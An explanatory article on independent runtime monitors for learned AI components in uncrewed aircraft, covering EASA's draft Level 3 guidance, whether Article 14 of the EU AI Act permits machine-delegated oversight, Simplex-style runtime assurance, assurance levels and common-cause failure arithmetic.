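# Independent operational oversight monitors for autonomous AI in aircraft: what they must detect and when they should intervene

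## What is an operational oversight monitor, and why would an aircraft need one?

An operational oversight monitor is a separate system that watches an artificial intelligence (AI) component during flight and intervenes when the component or its surroundings no longer match what the authorities approved. It may issue an alert, restrict what the component can do, or take control away from it. Pilots have always done this job for ordinary automation. Giving it to a machine became a pressing question in June 2026, when the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which certifies aircraft in the EU, published draft guidance on AI that flies with its human user far away or absent. The draft was open for comment until 12 August and is the last concept paper planned under EASA's AI roadmap (EASA, 2026). It indicates what the agency is likely to ask of manufacturers, although it is not law.

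Strictly, the *monitor* is the part that observes and judges. An *operational oversight system* combines the monitor with the logic that chooses a response and the power to carry it out. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), mefby's blog summary of the opening chapters of EASA's draft, reports that the draft uses this term for an independent system that takes over the human's monitoring role.

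### Why the usual route to approval fails

Engineers build a conventional autopilot from requirements. They start with what the aircraft must do, such as hold a selected altitude, divide that into requirements for each computer and piece of software, and write code to meet them. They test the code against each requirement, and an inspector can trace any line back to the requirement it serves. As EASA explains in its 2024 concept paper *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications*, regulators accept that disciplined development has made software errors unlikely enough, and they use probability calculations only for hardware.

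A *learned component*, a part whose behaviour comes from training on data, breaks this chain. For example, the requirement "locate the runway in a camera image" is easy to write down, but nobody knows how to divide it into rules about pixels, so engineers use a neural network. They collect images with the runway marked, and a training algorithm adjusts the network's internal numbers until its answers match the marks. An inspector who read all these numbers would find none that corresponds to a requirement. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes classical algorithms, whose behaviour is determined by instructions, from learned ones, whose behaviour is determined by data.

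Werner (2025), in *Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI-Based Applications Compatible to Future EASA Regulations*, calls requirement-driven certification unsuitable for AI-based systems. EASA, however, keeps requirements for the system as a whole and changes the method only for the layers that learn.

Testing cannot fill the gap, because there are too many possible images to try. A colour image of 640 by 640 pixels contains about 1.2 million values, each with 256 possible settings, so the number of possible images has almost three million digits. Most of these are noise that no camera would produce, but even the realistic ones are far too many to test. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) trained a runway detector on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways and then ran it on 2,212 images of 79 other runways.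 It made an error on about 20% of them, although the software had no fault that a code inspection could have found. The figure does not predict how a finished product would perform, because this was a small research network and the marking was strict (the area shared by the predicted and true boxes had to reach 70% of their combined area). An error on a single image also would not necessarily lead to a bad landing.

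EASA's substitute is *learning assurance*, which is evidence that the training data were correct and representative and that the component performs well enough on data not used in training. The developer must also declare the conditions for which that evidence holds. The *operational domain* (OD) is the set of conditions under which the whole AI-based system may operate. The *operational design domain* (ODD) is the more detailed set for which engineers designed and tested the learned component. mefby reports that EASA treats the two as a "proxy" for traceability in the 2026 draft. Engineers can say that an output was produced within the declared limits, even though they cannot say which rule produced it.

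That argument depends on something on board checking that the aircraft is still inside its operational design domain (ODD). A *domain exit* occurs when the aircraft or its inputs leave the ODD, and the evidence behind the approval then no longer applies. In 2024, EASA already expected developers to detect such exits, even for AI that only assists a pilot. However, *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, 2026) points out that the agency prescribes neither tools nor processes for meeting its objectives.

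### A landing by camera

Suppose an uncrewed cargo aircraft is on final approach, flying at 40 m/s down a 3-degree path, so it descends at about 2.1 m/s (40 × sin 3°). A camera in the nose feeds a network that locates the runway, and the flight controls use that location to steer.

Our hypothetical aircraft can have the same ODD that Dario and colleagues used. The runway must have distinctive markings and be fully visible, in clear daylight without fog or rain. The aircraft must be between 3 and 0.08 nautical miles from the runway, on a path angle between 2.2 and 3.8 degrees, with further limits on sideways position and attitude. On the 3-degree path, it enters this region about 290 m up and leaves it a little over two minutes later at about 8 m. One nautical mile out, it should be 97 m up, and anywhere from 71 to 123 m is permitted.

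The system has four parts. The learned component is the camera network. The monitor watches the network and its surroundings. A switch determines which component's commands reach the flight controls. The fallback is a simpler, trusted behaviour, in this case a go-around, in which the aircraft adds power, stops descending and climbs away, steering by satellite and inertial sensors without the camera. Engineers call this pattern *runtime assurance*.

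Now suppose fog drifts across the near end of the runway when the aircraft is one nautical mile away, 46 seconds from touchdown. The network still returns an answer, but it has begun to misidentify a wet taxiway as the runway, and the aircraft starts to drift left. The monitor detects that the contrast in the images has fallen below the range set for the ODD, and that the gap between the position implied by the network's answer and the satellite position is growing. Once several images in a row give the same result, which rules out a momentary glitch, the decision logic triggers an override. The switch disconnects the network and connects the fallback. The aircraft loses about 2 m of height every second until the descent stops, and then it climbs away.

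The monitor in this case used more than one kind of evidence. There are four that it may watch:

- Operating conditions: it compares measurements such as distance, path angle and visibility with the limits of the ODD.
- Inputs: it looks for an *out-of-distribution input*, one unlike the training data even if every measured condition is in range.
- Outputs: it checks the network's answers, and sometimes the signals inside the network, for signs of error, such as a runway that jumps from one image to the next.
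- Aircraft state: it checks height, speed and flight path for danger, whatever the cause.

Operating conditions alone can be a poor guide to whether a network's output is correct. In the runway experiment, the published figures imply that the network erred on about 20% of images taken inside the permitted range of positions and attitudes, and about 22% of those taken outside it.

A monitor can be wrong in two ways. A *missed detection* is a failure to intervene when intervention was needed. In the fog, the aircraft would carry on towards the taxiway. A *false alarm* is an alert or override when the component was working safely, which wastes an approach and requires another attempt. Dario and colleagues measured both, image by image, for three monitors working together, one each for operating conditions, inputs and the network's internal signals. Out of every 1,000 images, the network was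 wrong on 202. The monitors rejected 97 of those and missed 105. They also rejected 311 images on which the network had been right. The researchers consider the loss of availability too high for safety-critical use.

### How rare a failure has to be

Aviation authorities grade a failure by its worst credible effect and then limit how often it may happen. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) describes this scheme for large aeroplanes in its circular *AC 25.1309-1*, and European guidance uses the same terms.

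| Severity | Typical effect | Probability term | Usual target per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins or a little more work for the crew | Probable | Below 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Clearly smaller safety margins or much more work for the crew | Remote | Below 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | A crew too burdened to work accurately, or serious or fatal injury to a few occupants | Extremely remote | Below 1 in 10 million |
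| Catastrophic | No continued safe flight and landing | Extremely improbable | Below 1 in 1 billion |

The figure for minor failures is a reference value that applicants need not prove by calculation. At the other end, according to the training company Sassofia's (2024) account of the European rules, an "extremely improbable" failure is one that nobody expects to happen even once in the entire operational life of all aeroplanes of the type. As an example of a catastrophic failure, Sassofia (2021) gives the loss of all attitude information, which leaves a crew unable to tell which way up the aircraft is.

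The one-in-a-billion target comes from a rough calculation. *AMJ 25.1309*, from Europe's former Joint Aviation Authorities, started with a historical rate of about one serious accident per million flight hours from operational and airframe causes. About a tenth of those accidents came from aircraft systems, so new designs should have no more than one per ten million flight hours from all system failures combined. Regulators then assumed that an aircraft has about a hundred possible catastrophic failures and gave each an equal share of that limit, or one per billion flight hours.

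These definitions also assume people on board. For the cargo aircraft, the people at risk are on the ground and in other aircraft, and an authority may set different figures for it.

Severity also determines the *assurance level*, which is how rigorous regulators require the evidence from a function's development to be. For airborne systems the levels run from A, for functions whose failure could be catastrophic, to E, for those whose failure has no effect on safety. In 2024 EASA said it would at first accept no learned items at levels A or B, because experience was limited and some methods for showing compliance did not yet exist. Under the 2026 draft, mefby reports, an AI that demonstrably makes operations safer overall could qualify for a reduction of one level, though never for the most catastrophic failures.

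A neural network that uses a camera to land an aircraft would need to meet level A if nothing else could stop its errors from causing a crash. A designer who wants to use a network that does not meet level A must add something else, built and verified by conventional means, to catch those errors in time. A monitor with a trusted fallback is the obvious candidate, provided that no single event can disable both it and the network.

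### When no pilot is watching

EASA sorts aviation AI by how much authority it takes from the human:

- Level 0: the AI processes information in the background, with no direct user and no link to a decision.
- Level 1: the AI informs a person (1A) or helps that person to choose (1B), and the person decides.
- Level 2: the AI can select and carry out actions, under a person who directs it (2A) or shares the task with it (2B) and who can override it at any moment.
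- Level 3: the AI has full authority, either with a remote human who steps in when alerted (3A) or with no human involved (3B).

The level is fixed at design and reflects the most the system can do, so the cargo aircraft does not drop to Level 2 when somebody is watching.

EASA's first formal rule proposal on AI, from November 2025, covers Levels 1 and 2 but not Level 3, according to Aviacionaldia's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025).

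At Level 2 the pilot is, in effect, the monitor. In EASA's example, the pilot goes around although the AI has decided to continue an automatic landing. The pilot needs no alert because the view through the windscreen is evidence enough. At Level 3A the human may be supervising a whole fleet and takes back authority over one aircraft "upon alerting". If the alert never comes, the human cannot intervene in practice, so this *remote oversight* can be no better than the function that raises the alert. At Level 3B there is nobody to alert, and the operational oversight system has to decide and act, which EASA calls *delegated oversight*. If that system misses a problem, there is no pilot who might notice it, as there is at Level 2, and the aircraft has only whatever other protections its designers built in.

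### Fault checks and regulators

Autopilots have long had their own checks. The FAA's *AC 25.1309-1A*, issued in 1988, cites requirements for system monitoring, failure warning and the means for the crew to take corrective action. These checks mostly look for broken equipment, such as a sensor that disagrees with its duplicate, a signal that stops or a computer that fails its self-test. They would miss the error in the fog, where the camera accurately records the fog and the processor runs the network exactly as its developers intended, but the network's answer is still wrong. The 1988 requirements also assume that a crew will respond to the warning, and the cargo aircraft has no crew.

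In aviation, "oversight" already has another meaning, the supervision of companies by an authority. In a paper for a September 2026 conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) lists what this involves for AI, including access to documents, audits and test evidence, and questions about how a company detects degraded performance once its system is in service. This supervision takes months or years, so although it can lead to a fleet being grounded, it cannot turn away an aircraft 46 seconds from the runway. The monitor's records can still help with it. EASA expects developers to collect data in service and check that their design assumptions still hold, and a log of every alert and override is an obvious source for that.

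## Does EU law allow a machine to do the overseeing?

No binding EU aviation rule yet decides whether a machine may oversee AI in aircraft. Article 14 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk AI systems. On its plain wording, a machine cannot be the only overseer. But Article 14 does not apply directly to aircraft. The European Commission only has to take it into account when adopting detailed aviation rules. EASA's June 2026 draft proposes delegated oversight within that leeway.

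### What Article 14 requires

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act in July 2026 but did not change Article 14. The European Commission's *Article 14*, an online copy of the text as of 27 July 2026, has no passages marked as new or amended. The Omnibus did change how the article comes to apply to products such as aircraft.

Paragraph 1 requires developers to design a high-risk system so that "natural persons", the legal term for human beings, can effectively oversee it while it is in use. Under paragraph 2, the purpose of this oversight is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, in particular those that remain after a developer has met the Act's other requirements.

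Under paragraph 3, oversight measures must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". The provider (the company that develops the system) can build measures into the system where technically feasible, specify measures for the deployer (the organisation that uses it), or do both. Greater autonomy and greater risk both seem to call for more oversight.

Paragraph 4 lists what the people assigned to oversight must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

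- understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance;
- stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide, in any particular situation, not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or stop the system with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

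Experimental evidence supports the warning about automation bias. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), a paper that models the limits of human oversight, cites an experiment in which 40 clinicians diagnosed knee ligament injuries from scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance.

The "safe state" needs some interpretation in aviation, because an aircraft cannot stop in the air. Only the AI system has to halt. Disconnecting the camera network and starting a go-around would plausibly meet this condition, since the aircraft keeps flying under its trusted fallback.

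Paragraph 5 covers only certain systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. At least two people must confirm an identification before anyone acts on it, except in policing, migration, border control and asylum where the law considers this requirement disproportionate. The paragraph does not directly apply to aircraft, but its wording matters to the argument about proportionality below.

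### How the requirement reaches an aircraft

Under Article 6(1) of the AI Act, product-related AI is high-risk if it meets two conditions. The AI must be a safety component of a product covered by a law listed in Annex I, or be such a product itself. The product must also need a third-party conformity assessment, which is a check by an outside body before the product goes on the market.

A *safety component* is a component that fulfils a safety function or whose failure endangers people or property. The Omnibus added that a component fulfils a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to health and safety. It also excluded AI used solely for purposes such as convenience or performance optimisation, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The camera network in our example is intended to guide the aircraft, but it qualifies as a safety component because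 a wrong answer could cause a crash. The monitor fulfils a safety function because its purpose is to prevent such a crash.

These rules apply to the monitor in its own right only if it is an AI system. The Act's definition, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers machine-based systems that infer from their inputs how to generate outputs. That would include a neural network trained to recognise unfamiliar images, but probably not a program that compares the aircraft's height with a limit set by an engineer.

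Section A of Annex I lists laws on products such as toys, lifts and medical devices, to which the Act's high-risk requirements apply directly, though the Omnibus allows some requirements to be relaxed where a product law already gives equivalent protection. Section B lists laws on cars, trains, ships, aircraft and, since the Omnibus, machinery. As artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex I* shows, the entry for the EU's basic aviation law, Regulation (EU) 2018/1139, covers only the design, production and marketing of unmanned aircraft and their engines, propellers, parts and remote-control equipment. It therefore includes the uncrewed cargo aircraft and the ground station from which somebody might supervise it, but not an airliner with pilots.

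Article 2(2) exempts Section B products from most of the Act. The provisions that still apply are Article 6(1), the new Article 60a on real-world testing, and Articles 102 to 112, which mostly amend other laws. Three articles on regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised test environments, apply only once the aviation rules have integrated the Act's high-risk requirements. Article 14 is not one of these provisions, so a manufacturer of uncrewed aircraft does not have to comply with it directly.

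Article 14 can still affect aviation through Article 108 of the AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 108*), which inserts a clause into six articles of the aviation law that empower the Commission to make detailed rules. When the Commission uses those powers for AI safety components, the requirements in Chapter III, Section 2 of the AI Act, including Article 14, "shall be taken into account". Two of the six articles concern uncrewed aircraft, and others concern airworthiness and air traffic management. The Omnibus added the same clause to seven more articles, including those on air operations. The clause depends on whether the AI is a safety component, not on Annex I, so it also covers AI in crewed airliners.

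Article 108 has applied since 27 July 2026. For products in Annex I, the high-risk requirements apply only from 2 August 2028, a year later than originally planned. That date matters mainly to makers of Section A products. The aviation clauses require the Commission to consider Article 14 whenever it writes a relevant rule, but they set no deadline for writing one.

### How strong is a duty to take something into account?

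The Omnibus moved machinery from Section A to Section B, which puts it in the same position as uncrewed aircraft. But it also ordered the Commission to adopt, by 2 August 2028, new machinery rules that "ensure" the relevant AI Act requirements "are reflected", with a level of protection consistent with the Act. In the same document, the legislators used a weaker verb for aviation and set no date. This suggests that they meant to leave more room for adaptation in aviation.

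The recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the start of an EU law, support both readings. Under Recital 44 of the Omnibus, the Commission should work from the "technical and regulatory specificities" of civil aviation and not interfere with its existing approval system. The same recital describes the seven added clauses as a correction to ensure that the mandatory requirements are "fully covered". Under Recital 27, the laws in Section B are expected to incorporate requirements "corresponding to" Articles 8 to 15 in due course. A corresponding requirement need not be identical, but a rule with no human oversight at all would be hard to describe as corresponding to Article 14.

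The most defensible reading is that the Commission may adapt Article 14 to aviation if it gives reasons, but may not ignore it. Article 108 requires the Commission, not EASA, to take the Act's requirements into account. mefby's claim that the article orders EASA to incorporate them into aviation rules is therefore too strong.

Article 60a could make Article 14 relevant earlier. It lets member states allow real-world tests of AI in Section B products, and according to recital 27, these tests are meant to check whether the systems conform to Articles 8 to 15. The member state must first adopt a framework of detailed requirements and notify the Commission. A trial of the cargo aircraft under such a framework would have to address human oversight even if the Commission had not yet written an aviation rule about it.

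### What EASA has proposed

EASA's rule proposal of November 2025, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, contains draft specifications for trustworthy AI. EASA says it wrote them in response to the section of the AI Act that Article 108 refers to. The consultation lasted three months, according to Digital Watch's *EU aviation regulator opens debate on AI oversight and safety*. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* reports that the proposal sets high-level, technology-neutral requirements and leaves the existing rules for each sector of aviation unchanged.

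The proposal fits easily with Article 14 because it stops at Level 2, where there is still an obvious natural person to oversee the system, who can see the situation and take control. Meeting Article 14 becomes difficult at Level 3.

*Concept Paper Proposed Issue 03*, which EASA released on 3 June 2026, covers Level 3 AI. It proposes remote oversight at Level 3A and delegated oversight at Level 3B. The programme for EASA's Cologne conference in August 2025 had already included a panel on human oversight in Level 3 AI, with speakers from Boeing, Airbus and Rolls-Royce (EASA, 2025).

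mefby reports that EASA designed both to satisfy Article 14, but does not set out the legal reasoning. For remote oversight the link is easy to see, since there is still a person at the end of the alert. For delegated oversight it depends on whether a system that emulates a human overseer can provide human oversight.

| Text | What it covers | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | Human oversight of high-risk AI | Law, but not directly applicable to aircraft |
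| AI Act, Article 108, and the Omnibus clauses | Duty to take the Act's requirements into account in aviation rules | Binding on the Commission since 27 July 2026 |
| NPA 2025-07 | AI at Levels 1 and 2 | Formal proposal, not binding |
| Concept Paper Proposed Issue 03 | Extends the guidance to Level 3 | Draft guidance, not binding; comments closed on 12 August 2026 |

In early December, EASA's website still labelled the concept paper "Proposed Issue 3". The agency had said in June that a consolidation phase would follow the consultation. Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that the agency was working out how to apply its AI framework to individual areas of aviation, including Level 3 systems. Even finished specifications would not settle the matter, because EASA issues specifications itself but the Commission adopts the binding rules.

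Although a concept paper is formally only guidance, its contents can become a condition of approval before any of this is complete. When an aircraft has a novel feature that existing standards do not cover, EASA can impose a *special condition*, a requirement written for that project. In its 2023 AI roadmap, EASA noted that it was already applying its first two concept papers to certification projects through special conditions. Those papers dealt with AI that supports people such as pilots and air traffic controllers, so they do not set a precedent for approving an aircraft that nobody oversees.

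### The case for delegation

Supporters of delegated oversight can argue from the purpose of Article 14, which is to reduce risk. In the fog example, the aircraft is 46 seconds from touchdown. A distant supervisor has to notice the alert, work out what is wrong and send a command, which may take longer than that. An automatic monitor can act within a few images. If the monitor prevents more accidents than a human supervisor would, requiring a human seems to defeat the purpose of the rule.

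Paragraph 3 also gives them some support, because it allows "either one or both" of two kinds of measure, those built into the system and those left to the deployer. A provider may therefore rely entirely on built-in measures, such as an independent monitor with a fallback. Recital 73 of the AI Act supports this, as it describes oversight measures that guarantee, where appropriate, built-in operational constraints that the system cannot override. A monitor that disconnects the camera network, and that the network cannot disable, fits that description closely.

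A less obvious argument comes from the structure of the Act. Article 14(1) requires that systems be designed so that people can oversee them. The duty to assign people to that role is in Article 26. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* explains that this article requires deployers to assign oversight to competent, trained staff with sufficient authority. Article 26 is in Section 3 of the chapter, and the aviation clauses refer only to Section 2. Article 108 therefore requires the Commission to take into account that people must be able to oversee an aircraft's AI, but not that deployers must assign people to do so.

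This is a good argument for letting the monitor act first, and perhaps for not having a supervisor watch every approach. It is a weaker argument for Level 3B, because an aircraft that people could oversee but normally do not is different from one that gives them no way to intervene.

### The case against

The main objection to a machine overseer is the phrase "natural persons", which appears in both paragraph 1, which defines the duty, and paragraph 4, which lists the abilities overseers need. The words "as appropriate and proportionate" in paragraph 4 limit how much of each ability they need, but do not remove the requirement for human overseers. Paragraph 3 likewise concerns measures that make human oversight effective, and a built-in measure can help a person oversee without replacing them.

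Paragraph 5 strengthens this reading. It requires a second person to confirm a biometric match, and the legislators wrote an explicit exception for cases where that would be disproportionate. They wrote no such exception for autonomous vehicles or aircraft. Recital 73 also supports delegation less than it first appears to, because the sentence that calls for built-in constraints also calls for a system that is responsive to the human operator. The constraints are in addition to a responsive system and a competent overseer.

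The list of abilities makes the difference between the two forms of oversight clearer:

| Ability in Article 14(4) | Remote supervisor (Level 3A) | Operational oversight system (Level 3B) |
|---|---|---|
| Understand and monitor | Possible with a good display, but harder with a whole fleet to supervise | Monitors continuously, but only for the problems its designers provided for |
| Stay aware of automation bias | A real concern, especially after many uneventful flights | No clear equivalent in a machine |
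| Interpret the output | Needs the camera image or a reliable summary of it | Can compare the output with other sensors |
| Disregard or override | Possible if the alert arrives in time | Automatic |
| Stop in a safe state | Possible if the radio link works | Automatic, by a go-around |

The machine does well on the last two rows, which are about acting quickly, but worse on the first two. A person may recognise a danger that no designer thought of, which is one reason to have a person as a backstop. The requirement to stay aware of over-reliance only makes sense for a human overseer, so paragraph 4 as a whole is hard to read as a list of functions a machine could perform.

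If the monitor is itself a trained neural network meant to prevent accidents, it is an AI safety component, and the requirement for human oversight applies to it too. Adding a second learned monitor to watch the first would not solve this, because the second would also need human oversight. A monitor made of conventional, hand-written checks avoids the problem, although it may miss errors that a learned one would catch.

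The Commission also seems unwilling to accept nominal human involvement. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* reports that the Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk classification say adding a person does not take a system out of the high-risk class if that person cannot in fact overturn the output. The guidelines are only a draft and concern a different provision, Article 6(3), but the same reasoning would count against a remote supervisor whose alert arrives ten seconds before touchdown. EASA similarly warns that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. Having someone at the ground station is therefore not sufficient by itself to make remote oversight comply with Article 14.

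There is political resistance too. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots' associations, insists on human authority over the flight. Its view of what the law should require does not settle what Article 14 means, but the Commission will hear it when it drafts the rules. Eding Yi argues in the World Economic Forum's *AI in aviation* (2026) that certifying an intelligent machine is not enough, and that regulators must also define the authority under which it operates. Approval of the cargo aircraft's monitor would show that it works to some standard, but someone would still have to authorize it to abandon a landing without human approval.

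### Do the people behind the monitor count as overseers?

A defender of delegated oversight could reply that people are still involved. Engineers chose the contrast limit that triggers the go-around, EASA officials approved it, a dispatcher released the aircraft for this flight, and an analyst will read the log tomorrow. On this view, people did their overseeing in advance, and the monitor carries out their decisions.

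In Principle's legal commentary *Human oversight of AI systems* distinguishes "human-on-the-loop" oversight, in which a person monitors a specific automated process, from "human-in-command" oversight. In the second model, people keep general control over the system and can decide whether to use it, but they do not necessarily monitor what it does in each case. The commentary assumes that people then control only how the system operates overall. Delegated oversight, with engineers, officials and analysts in the background, is human-in-command at best.

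Article 14 also requires that the overseer be able to override the output "in any particular situation" and intervene in the system's operation. The dispatcher comes closest, because they can refuse to release a flight when fog is forecast. The analyst can recommend grounding the fleet after a bad week. But neither they nor the engineers can do anything about this approach once the network has mistaken the taxiway for the runway. Counting them as overseers would also let almost any product satisfy the article, since every AI system has designers.

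The work of the people who choose the monitor's limits and review its record still matters legally, because it is part of providing the built-in measures that paragraph 3 allows. EASA also suggests that regulators ask applicants who remains responsible for a decision or action under advanced automation. A manufacturer could answer by naming the people who set the limits and still have nobody who meets the description in paragraph 4.

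The design most likely to satisfy Article 14 therefore combines machine and human oversight. The monitor acts first, because it is faster, and a supervisor on the ground can check on the flight at any time and order a go-around or a diversion without waiting for an alert. This would be closer to Level 3A than to 3B in EASA's scheme, and the operator would need staff and a reliable data link. Part of the legal problem would remain, because if the link failed during the approach, the aircraft would have only its monitor until contact returned. The rules would still need to specify how long the aircraft may fly without the link and what it may attempt during that time.

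## How separate must the monitor be from the AI it watches?

The monitor should share nothing with the learned component that could mislead or disable both at once. Complete separation is impossible because both fly on the same aircraft through the same weather. Designers therefore have to identify what the two still share and count it as a separate risk. That risk can outweigh all the others. In the calculation below, fog that affects both makes undetected errors a hundred times more frequent.

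### The Simplex architecture

Runtime assurance goes back to the *Simplex architecture*, which Lui Sha described in a 2001 paper. It runs two controllers side by side, one built for performance and one for safety. In a dissertation from Sha's university, Crenshaw (2008) describes the result as a system with the features of the performance controller and the safety of the safety controller.

Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the idea with a sorting program. Suppose engineers have a slow program that they have proved always sorts a list correctly, and a much faster one that they cannot verify. They can still use the fast program if a small verified routine lets it reorder the items but not add, delete or change any, and then checks that the result is in order. If the check fails or time runs out, the slow program sorts the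 list. The final list is correct no matter what is wrong with the fast program.

Flight control is harder, because it may be impossible to tell whether a command is correct. Sha's solution is for the monitor to check the command's consequences and let it through only if the aircraft would remain in a state that the simple controller can handle. Foo's slides on the 2001 paper, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, call this set of states the *recovery region*. It has to be smaller than the set of safe states because in some safe states it is already too late for the simple controller to prevent danger, just as a driver cannot avoid a wall by braking just before hitting it.

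In our landing example, the camera network is the untrusted function and the go-around is the simple controller. The Boeing 777 applies the same principle to conventional software. According to Sha, its normal controller is new and complex, while its secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747 that had been in use for more than 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within limits that the secondary controller can manage.

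Sha lists three properties that engineers must verify: faults in the untrusted software cannot corrupt the simple component or the switching software, the simple component runs on time, and it works correctly despite every fault the engineers have assumed possible. The first property requires separation, and the other two are hard to guarantee without it.

### Why the monitor has the higher assurance level

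The landing can be safe even when the network is wrong, as long as the monitor, the switch and the fallback work. If they fail, nothing stops the network's error from reaching the flight controls, so they need the assurance level that the landing function as a whole requires. This includes the fallback, which has sole control after an override.

*Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual allocation for a function whose failure could be catastrophic, with level A for the monitor and level C for the complex function it checks. This saves work only if the monitor is much simpler than the function. The allocation also fits EASA's 2024 position that it would at first accept no learned items at levels A or B. Under that position, a neural network could be assigned level C at most, which is also the minimum this allocation permits.

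Fenn and colleagues list three conditions for it:

- The function must meet at least level C, and the designer may take credit for the monitor only once, so a reduction made for the whole aircraft system cannot be repeated inside it.
- The monitor must correctly detect every failure condition of the AI function under all operating conditions.
- No failure of the AI function may cause the monitor to fail.

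They think isolation can in principle satisfy the last condition, but are unsure whether AI-based functions can satisfy the other two. Detecting every failure looks especially difficult, since the three monitors in Dario and colleagues' runway experiment missed about half of the network's errors on single images.

The assurance levels also affect where the monitor belongs. Fenn and colleagues explain why putting it in the same software package as the network, and feeding it the images that package has processed, defeats its purpose. Developers might combine the two because they usually process an image before the network receives it, for example by resizing it and rejecting invalid values, and some of these steps resemble a monitor's checks. If the whole package meets only level C, the monitor is no more trustworthy than the network. If the package has to meet level A, the developer must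 verify the network to the standard that runtime assurance was supposed to make unnecessary.

Shared pre-processing can also hide the problem the monitor is meant to detect. Suppose the software stretches the contrast of every image so that the network always receives a similar range of light and dark. Fog reduces contrast, but the stretching restores it. A monitor that measures contrast will therefore miss the fog unless it reads the original image.

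Something similar has happened in service. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, mention a 2008 Airbus A330 accident near Learmonth, Australia, caused by a poor algorithm for removing false spikes from measurements of the angle between the wing and the airflow. No independently designed software backed it up. Littlewood and Rushby conclude that sensor processing can be a single point of failure even in an otherwise diverse system.

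One remedy is to separate the safety-related input checks from the rest and develop them to the monitor's level. Routine steps, such as rescaling the numbers for the network, can then stay in the level C package.

### What the monitor and the network can share

A *common-cause failure* is one event that defeats the learned component and its monitor together. Separate sensors do not rule it out, because the two may have other things in common:

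| Shared element | Possible common-cause failure during the landing | A way to separate them |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Fog hides the runway from the one camera that both use | Give the monitor satellite and inertial positions |
| Computing hardware | The processor freezes, so the network's last answer stays in use and the monitor stops checking it | Use a second processor, and switch to the fallback if the monitor stops responding |
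| Power | A voltage drop restarts both computers 20 seconds from touchdown | Give the monitor its own supply |
| Software | Both use the same faulty routine to calculate position, so their answers agree and are both wrong | Write the calculation twice, by different methods |
| Training data | No image of a wet taxiway in fog was available for training the network or a learned monitor | Collect data elsewhere, or use a monitor that needs no training |
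| Development team | The engineers assume that a taxiway cannot look like a runway, so nobody writes a check for it | Have another team analyse the hazards |

Aviation has the most experience with separating hardware and power. *Design considerations in Boeing 777 fly-by-wire computers* (Yeh, 1998) describes triple redundancy in the aircraft's computing, electrical power, hydraulic power and communication paths. Extra copies protect against a broken part but not against a design error that all of them contain. *GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, 2026) reports that software faults shared by every identical copy are the main common-cause concern in digital control systems for nuclear plants. The established defence is to use different designs for the copies.

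Sensors need equal care. Lala (2019) identifies the angle-of-attack sensor as a single point of failure in the Boeing 737 MAX's automatic trim system. In our cargo aircraft, the monitor and the fallback both use satellite positions. If somebody jammed the signal, the monitor would lose one of its checks and the go-around would lose part of its guidance at the same time. The inertial sensors might be good enough for a short climb, but the designer would have to show that. The designer must therefore keep the monitor separate from the network and also ensure that the monitor and the fallback don't fail together.

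Fenn and colleagues discuss a proposal called model-centred assurance, in which the monitor uses the main system's inputs instead of having its own sensors. Its proponents expect the main system's perception to be better resourced and more capable than any monitor's. Their argument has some merit, since a monitor with only a satellite receiver could not detect a truck on the runway. A monitor with poorer information may also raise more false alarms, which gives designers a reason to limit its power to intervene.

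A 2005 incident analysed by Littlewood and Rushby shows where that can lead. Two engines of an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London stopped because the tanks feeding them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The computer that controlled fuel transfer was issuing the right commands but could not transmit them. Another device measured the fuel levels independently and could generate a low-fuel warning. However, the aircraft's warning computer ignored that warning unless both fuel computers had failed, and one of them was still healthy by the aircraft's criteria. The crew landed safely in Amsterdam.

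Littlewood and Rushby suspect that the designers wanted to avoid false alarms, because the fuel computers had access to more sensor data. The monitor had its own measurements, but its alarm depended on the condition of the fuel computers it was checking. The same misjudgement of what made a fuel computer healthy therefore left a faulty computer in charge and suppressed the warning about it.

### What a common cause does to the numbers

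Suppose the camera network makes a dangerous error once in 10,000 flight hours, and the monitor misses 1 in 1,000 of these errors. If the causes of the two failures are unrelated, we can multiply:

1/10,000 × 1/1,000 = 1 undetected dangerous error in 10 million hours

Now suppose the fog that misleads the network also blinds the monitor, so that it misses 1 in 10:

1/10,000 × 1/10 = 1 undetected dangerous error in 100,000 hours

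The first result is at the usual limit for hazardous failures, and the second is at the limit for major ones. Neither is close to the target for catastrophic failures, which is less than one in a billion. Littlewood and Rushby use an example fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, or about 10 million hours in total. Over the fleet's lifetime, the first result implies about one undetected error, and the second implies about a hundred, or three a year.

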